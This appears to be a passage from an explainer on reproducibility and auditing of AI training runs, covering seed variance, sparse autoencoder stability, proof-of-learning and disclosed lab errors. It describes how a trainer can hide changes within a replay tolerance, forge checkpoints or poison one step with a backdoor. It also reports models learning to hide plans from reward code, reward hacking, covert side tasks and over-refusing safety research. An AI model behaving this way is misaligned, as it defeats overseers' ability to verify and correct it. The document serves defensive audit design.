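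These models are far too small to refuse requests as a modern chat model does, so their stable accuracy is only weak evidence that safety behaviour is stable in large models. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* cites work by Lu and colleagues, who compared branches of one pre-training run that differed only in their final data. The branches refused requests similarly after supervised fine-tuning, but differently after identical post-training.

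### Do interpretability tools find the same features?

Some safety researchers look inside a language model for features that correspond to concepts such as deception. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The autoencoder has its own random seed, so the features it finds can vary even if the language model doesn't change.

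In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with different seeds. In a dictionary of 131,000 features, only 30% appeared with different seeds. A team that finds a "deception feature" with one seed might therefore not find it with another. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the dictionary is a useful way to divide up the model's activity rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

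In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the problem is less serious than it appears from the 30% figure. The features that reappear across seeds carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the model's activity and predict its output. The unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns in the text. Even when individual features differ between seeds, groups of them can still describe the same underlying structure. Researchers should check that a safety-relevant feature is stable before building a monitor on it.

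Retraining the language model is a stricter test. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) repeated an interpretability experiment on five versions of a 410-million-parameter model from PolyPythias, each trained with a different random seed. The main result held in most cases, but one model never learned the task the experiment was meant to explain, and the method failed on another.

### Would identical bits solve the problem?

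Someone could argue that deterministic training would make much of this effort unnecessary, because anyone could rerun the published code and get exactly the same model. This would settle disputes about what one run produced. But if a team repeats one seed bit for bit K times, every repeat has the same deviation from the average, so the variance becomes

Var = σ_b² + σ_s²/(Km)

The between-run term is no longer divided by K, so in the earlier example ten identical models would give an error of about 8 points, the same as one model.

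In *Phantom Gains*, exact repeats of the first seed would have shown a 4-point gain from majority voting every time. Researchers can reduce the temptation to pick a favourable seed by deciding on the list of seeds in advance. *Memory or a Clock?* fixed three pilot seeds and a rule for generating the other 27 before training began.

Supporters of bitwise reproducibility can reply that without it, nobody can tell a bug from random variation. If one of ten models behaves very differently and the team can't recreate its training, an error caused by a race condition or a faulty chip may not recur. With deterministic training, the team can examine each step and repeat the run on another server, as in the test for silent corruption.

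This is a good argument for deterministic training, but an exact repeat can't by itself show whether a bug or an unlucky seed caused a result, because many bugs repeat exactly too. In *Chasing Emergent Misalignment, Part 2*, the author switched from Gemma to Qwen, but the training data still contained Gemma's formatting marks. The loss fell anyway, and the author suspects that the mistake weakened the misalignment. Repeating that run bit for bit would have reproduced the mistake.

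A different result after correcting the formatting and rerunning the same seed also wouldn't have shown that the formatting was responsible, because even a harmless change, such as a new order of additions, can change the course of a run. To estimate the effect, the author would need to run several seeds with each format, but those runs wouldn't have to be deterministic. It is therefore possible to tell a bug from chance without identical bits, although having them makes it much easier to find the faulty line of code.

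Deterministic mode might add a few per cent to the compute a run needs, while training with ten seeds takes ten times as much compute as training with one. A team with enough compute for only three runs learns more about its finding from three seeds than from three copies of the same model, and it can still make each run deterministic in case one needs debugging.

### When one run is enough

One training run can prove that an outcome is possible. If a single model fine-tuned on insecure code tells users to harm people, and the original model doesn't, then this training can produce a model that does. Researchers need to sample enough answers to rule out a fluke, and should read them to check that the judge hasn't mistaken code for a malicious answer. To attribute the behavior to the insecure code, they also need a control model fine-tuned on different data, since any fine-tuning might have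 had the same effect. One run can also disprove a universal claim, such as the claim that a safety method always prevents misalignment.

A single run is much weaker evidence that something doesn't happen. Suppose a share f of all seeds would produce a misaligned model, and a team trains K models and finds none. The chance of this is (1 − f)^K, so the largest f that is still plausible at the 95% level is

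f = 1 − 0.05^(1/K)

After one good run, f could be as high as 95%. After ten, it could still be as high as 26%, and the team would need 59 good runs to bring that upper limit below 5%. These figures also assume that the test detects every misaligned model, which a test with 40 answers can't guarantee.

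## How can an outsider check a reported training run?

Repeating an experiment with many seeds is useful only if the runs happened as the paper describes. How much of this an outsider can check depends on what the developers release. Each row of this table adds to the rows above it.

| What the outsider has | What the outsider can check |
|---|---|
| The paper | Whether the numbers agree with one another and support the conclusions |
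| The final weights | Whether the finished model behaves as reported, on the original tests and on new ones |
| Intermediate checkpoints | When a behaviour appeared and whether it lasted |
| The code, and the data in their original order | What the model should have learned from, and whether the code contains a known bug |
| Full logs | Whether anyone interrupted, rewound or changed the run |
| The means to rerun a segment | Whether the stated code and data really turn one checkpoint into the next |

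An outsider can find some mistakes from the paper alone. Simple arithmetic was enough to question the 15-point standard deviation that Hochlehnert and colleagues reported for a 30-problem test. But an outsider can't confirm from the paper that the model exists or that the team ran the tests correctly.

### What open projects and closed developers release

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists OLMo, Marin, Apertus and Pythia among the language models whose developers released the training data and recipe along with the weights. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, also has public intermediate checkpoints. The OLMo 2 report left out five of the ten test scores that Donaghy and colleagues needed for a comparison, so they ran the tests themselves on the intermediate checkpoint from step 1,907,359. Where the report had used the same test format, their scores matched the published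 ones, including an exact match of 26.9 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

Only some definitions of open AI require this much. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) compares two. The highest class of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework requires the raw training data, intermediate checkpoints and log files. The Open Source AI Definition requires the code and weights but only a detailed description of the data, because developers often can't legally redistribute the text they trained on. The description has to let a skilled person build a "substantially equivalent" system. An outsider could then train a similar model, but couldn't check that the published model came from the data described.

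Companies with closed models usually publish a system card, a report on how the model performed in tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 covers areas such as chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and the risk of serious misalignment. Anthropic doesn't release the weights, checkpoints or training data, so outsiders can only read the report and prompt the model. However, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, received nonpublic evidence from Anthropic when it reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Other readers can't examine that evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgement.

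A checklist for conference authors, reprinted in *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026), accepts access to a hosted model as one way to make results reproducible. But Hatta points out that a vendor can change a model or withdraw the service. After that, nobody can ask the model new questions, collect more answers to the old ones or fine-tune it again with another seed. Outsiders can still rescore any answers the researchers saved, but they can't check whether those answers were typical. The audit of judges for emergent misalignment ran into this problem when its author could no longer use the original version of GPT-4o. Anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep testing it even if its developer takes it offline.

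### Replaying part of a run

Few outsiders can afford to repeat a large training run, but they can repeat parts of it:

1. The trainer publishes the code, the seed, and a hash of every checkpoint and of the data used between checkpoints. The trainer must do this before anyone chooses what to check, because the hashes make it practically impossible to substitute other files later.
2. The checker picks segments at random, obtains the starting checkpoint and data for each one, and confirms that they match the published hashes.
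3. The checker reruns each segment and compares the result with the next published checkpoint.

The checker should also confirm that the seed produces the initial weights and that the last checkpoint is the released model. Otherwise, the trainer could start from weights that already contain a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers).

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn designed their model OPEN-1B for this kind of check. It has 1.6 billion parameters and trained for 80,957 steps on 48 H100 GPUs. They published a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps, which divides the run into 810 segments. On one server with eight GPUs, their software processed 42,100 tokens per second, or about 5,260 per GPU. At that speed, one GPU would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step, 25 hours for a segment and 2.4 years for the whole run.

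Suppose a checker replays a random share f of the segments, and the trainer has altered a of them. The chance that the checker replays at least one altered segment is approximately

P = 1 − (1 − f)^a

| Share of segments checked | 1 altered segment | 10 altered segments | 50 altered segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

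A small sample is therefore enough to catch a trainer who invented much of the run, but it would probably miss a single alteration. An attacker may need only one, since Donaghy and colleagues cite research showing that a few data points can create a backdoor. A typical step in their run uses about 3,500 documents, so even several hundred poisoned documents would fit into one step.

To rule out such an attack, someone has to replay every segment. Donaghy and colleagues propose sharing the work among many independent auditors. The auditors would need to coordinate. If 810 people each picked one segment at random, they would leave about 37% unchecked. Some auditors might also report a match without doing the work, so giving each segment to several people would be safer.

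### How a trainer can exploit a tolerance

Because of rounding, an honest replay on ordinary GPUs often doesn't give identical weights, so the checker has to accept small differences. If W is the published checkpoint and W′ is the result of the replay, the segment passes when

‖W′ − W‖ ≤ ε

The tolerance ε has to be larger than the differences that honest replays produce, so a dishonest trainer can hide any change that stays within ε.

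These hidden changes can add up, because the checker starts each segment from the trainer's own checkpoint and so never measures the total deviation. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the run has 810 segments. If honest differences of that size point in random directions, they mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.28 (0.01 × √810). But a trainer who moves the weights by almost 0.01 in the same direction in every segment could shift them by up to 8 in total, and every segment would pass. Ordinary training might undo part of this shift, but the trainer could still change the weights by far more than ε.

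*Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Jia and colleagues, describes a way to verify that someone did the work of training a model. The trainer keeps checkpoints and a record of the data. A checker then reruns some of the updates and tests whether the results match the checkpoints within a set tolerance. The main threat is an attacker who could produce a convincing record with less computation than honest training requires.

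Five months later, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) described such an attack. The attacker takes someone else's finished model and invents a series of checkpoints that lead to it. They then make small changes to the training examples until training on them appears to lead from each checkpoint to the next, within the tolerance.

The paper found that honest replays usually differ more early in training than later, whereas the errors in the forged record stay about the same. A tolerance wide enough for the early steps is therefore too wide for the later ones. The paper suggests reducing the tolerance as training progresses. This would make the attack harder, although an attacker could forge the later steps more carefully.

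*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) also considers records that pass despite containing an update that honest training could not have produced. The original method saves time by rerunning only the largest updates, so an attacker can hide a false update among the smaller ones. Choosing segments at random prevents this, but a small sample would still probably miss a single false update.

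Proof-of-learning also addresses the wrong threat for many safety questions. It is meant to make faking a training run take at least as much computation as doing one, which offers little protection against a developer who did train the model but wants to hide some of the data.

### Removing the tolerance

A trainer can reduce the need for a tolerance by recording rounding decisions. Suppose both sides round a result to a whole number, and the trainer's GPU computes 2.4999 while the checker's computes 2.5001. The trainer gets 2 and the checker gets 3. If the trainer recorded that it rounded down, the checker can do the same and get 2. The checker should follow the record only when its own value is also close to the boundary. A dishonest trainer can still choose how to round some borderline values, but has much less freedom than under a tolerance on all the weights. Both sides have to compute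 at higher precision than the format they round to, and the trainer has to store the rounding decisions.

OPEN-1B avoids the problem by requiring identical bits on different kinds of hardware. Its software fixes the order of additions and calculates the data order from the seed, regardless of the number of GPUs. One device can therefore do each of the 48 GPUs' shares in turn, combine the gradients in the original order and compare a hash. The auditor can use an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor.

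Engineering problems interrupted the run, which consists of seven parts. The team used the same hashes to check its restarts, comparing those of steps that ran both before and after a restart. The training software also skips five updates whenever the gradient norm exceeds 5. This happened twice, and an auditor can apply the same rule during a replay.

This precision made training several times slower, so the team could train on only 400 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the similar OLMo 2 1B. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on tests, against 31.9 for the OLMo model. Rhyner and colleagues also point out that the OPEN-1B paper reports no replay on a different number of devices. The design should make this possible, but a published replay by an independent team would be much better evidence.

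Cryptography could in theory make replay unnecessary. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* suggests that the trainer could produce a mathematical proof that the stated algorithm and data led to the final weights. Most such methods need on the order of n log n operations to create a proof for a computation of n basic operations. For OPEN-1B, n is at least 10²¹, so even under favourable assumptions the proof would take about 70 times as much computation as the training.

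### What a matching replay can't show

Donaghy and colleagues write that the run's final hash "definitively proves" that the model was trained as declared. This is too strong. The hash prevents the trainer from changing the claim later, but the evidence that the claim is true comes from people replaying the steps.

A complete replay shows only that the published code and data produce the published model. In an earlier version of the OPEN-1B run, a bug set the gradients for the attention queries to zero. The team noticed that the overall gradient was slowly growing after about 116 billion tokens, and then found the bug. Someone who replayed that run with the same code would have got an identical model and missed the bug. An outsider with the logs could have noticed the growing gradient, so logs are useful even when exact replay is possible.

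The auditors also depend on RepOps, Gensyn's library of mathematical operations, which the paper calls proprietary. An error in RepOps could affect the original training and every audit in the same way. A second implementation by another team, designed to produce identical bits, would be a stronger check.

Replaying a published run also reveals nothing about runs that the developers abandoned. Readers know about the faulty OPEN-1B run only because the team described it. A safety team could train 20 models, publish the one that gives the fewest harmful answers and pass every audit of that run. Registering all planned runs before training would make this selection much easier to detect.

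### Reproducible builds for AI models

Software developers have a similar problem when they distribute compiled programs. A user can read the source code but can't easily tell whether the compiled program came from it. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. Projects such as Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, use reproducible builds to protect users from compromised build servers.

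Hatta proposes applying the method to AI. Developers would publish a complete list of inputs, including the exact training data, the initial weights or seed, the optimizer state at each checkpoint, and the software and hardware. The same inputs would have to produce the same weights. Independent organisations would retrain the model, or at least run it again, and publish hashes of the results. For systems that change their own training code, Hatta also wants a signed log of every change and, as a research goal, for each change to leave the training process reproducible.

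Hatta accepts that full reproducibility isn't a realistic requirement for a model with a trillion parameters at 2026 prices. The proposal would start with small, specialised models and let checkers rebuild only parts of a run. Where bit-identical results aren't practical, developers could state a "reproducibility budget" made up of a numerical tolerance and a statistical test.

Such a budget would make the proposal easier to adopt but would also bring back the weakness of proof-of-learning. It would work better against accidental faults, which don't adapt to the test, than against deliberate fraud. The legal limits on sharing data are also unresolved, and a checker who can't obtain the data can't replay the run.

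### Errors that developers have disclosed

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes an error that could have affected how well people can monitor the model. During reinforcement learning, the model writes out its reasoning before it acts or answers. Anthropic tries to hide this reasoning from the code that calculates the reward. If the reward depends on the reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good and leave out plans that would lower its reward.

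For Mythos Preview, the reward code had access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes. These episodes involved office tasks, operating a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the passage that discloses it, Anthropic doesn't explain how it found the error.

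*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that checking 100 random inputs to the reward code would likely have revealed the problem, if the inspector knew what to look for. With 8% of episodes affected, a random sample of 100 has about a 1 in 4,200 chance (0.92^100) of including none of them. Redwood Research also suggests changing only the reasoning in some episodes and checking whether the reward changes.

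Outsiders would have needed access to the reward code or its inputs to use either test. They would also have struggled to detect the error from the model's behaviour, because ordinary users see only automatic summaries of its reasoning and even Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the model.

Anthropic's tests don't settle the question. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without being noticed, the success rate with long reasoning rose from about 0% for earlier models to 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The error may have contributed, but Mythos Preview is also more capable. Comparing it with Opus 4.6 can't separate the two causes, because the error affected both models. To measure the error's effect, Anthropic would have to repeat the training without it.

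Anthropic discloses in the same document that it trained Mythos Preview on some faulty environments, which are training tasks with their own scoring code. Checks before training had found and fixed many problems, including opportunities for reward hacking, but missed others, which Anthropic discovered from the model's behaviour during training. Outsiders could not have found the faulty environments because they had no access to the tasks or the training records.

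In another case, Anthropic found that an imbalance between safety datasets had made a model refuse too many requests for help with AI safety research. It traced the problem by showing that certain features of a prompt's style increased refusals. An outsider could have run the same test, but would have needed the training data to link the effect to the imbalance.

### What a safety paper should record

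*When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026), a study of detecting backdoors in language models that classify text, describes its runs in fair detail. It lists three seeds, the size of each data split, the fine-tuning settings and the number format, and reports that each update combined gradients from four rounds of one example each. A reader who also knew the software version and whether the optimizer ran on the CPU could tell whether the DeepSpeed bug might have affected the results.

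A safety paper should record:

- Every run the team started, with its seed and the reason for any exclusion. This would reveal that the team had reported only its most favourable runs.
- Hashes of the starting weights, the training data and the final weights, along with the order of the examples. A mismatch would reveal that someone had used the wrong file, or that a restart had skipped or repeated data.
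- The exact code, library versions, number format and memory settings. These would show whether a bug discovered later could have affected the run.
- The type and number of GPUs, how they shared the model, and which server ran each experiment. This would expose a difference between two groups of models that came from one faulty server.
- Every interruption, rollback and change of settings, with the step number. A reader could then see whether a behaviour appeared just after an intervention.
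- The loss and gradient size at every step. A sudden or gradual change could point to a loss spike or missing gradients.
- A random sample of the exact text used for training, with the tokens that count towards the loss marked, and of the inputs to any reward code. This would reveal a wrong loss mask, another model's formatting marks, or reasoning that the reward code shouldn't see.
- The test prompts, all the model's answers, the inference settings, and the version and instructions of the judge. With these, an outsider could find answers that the judge had scored wrongly, even after the company had withdrawn the model.
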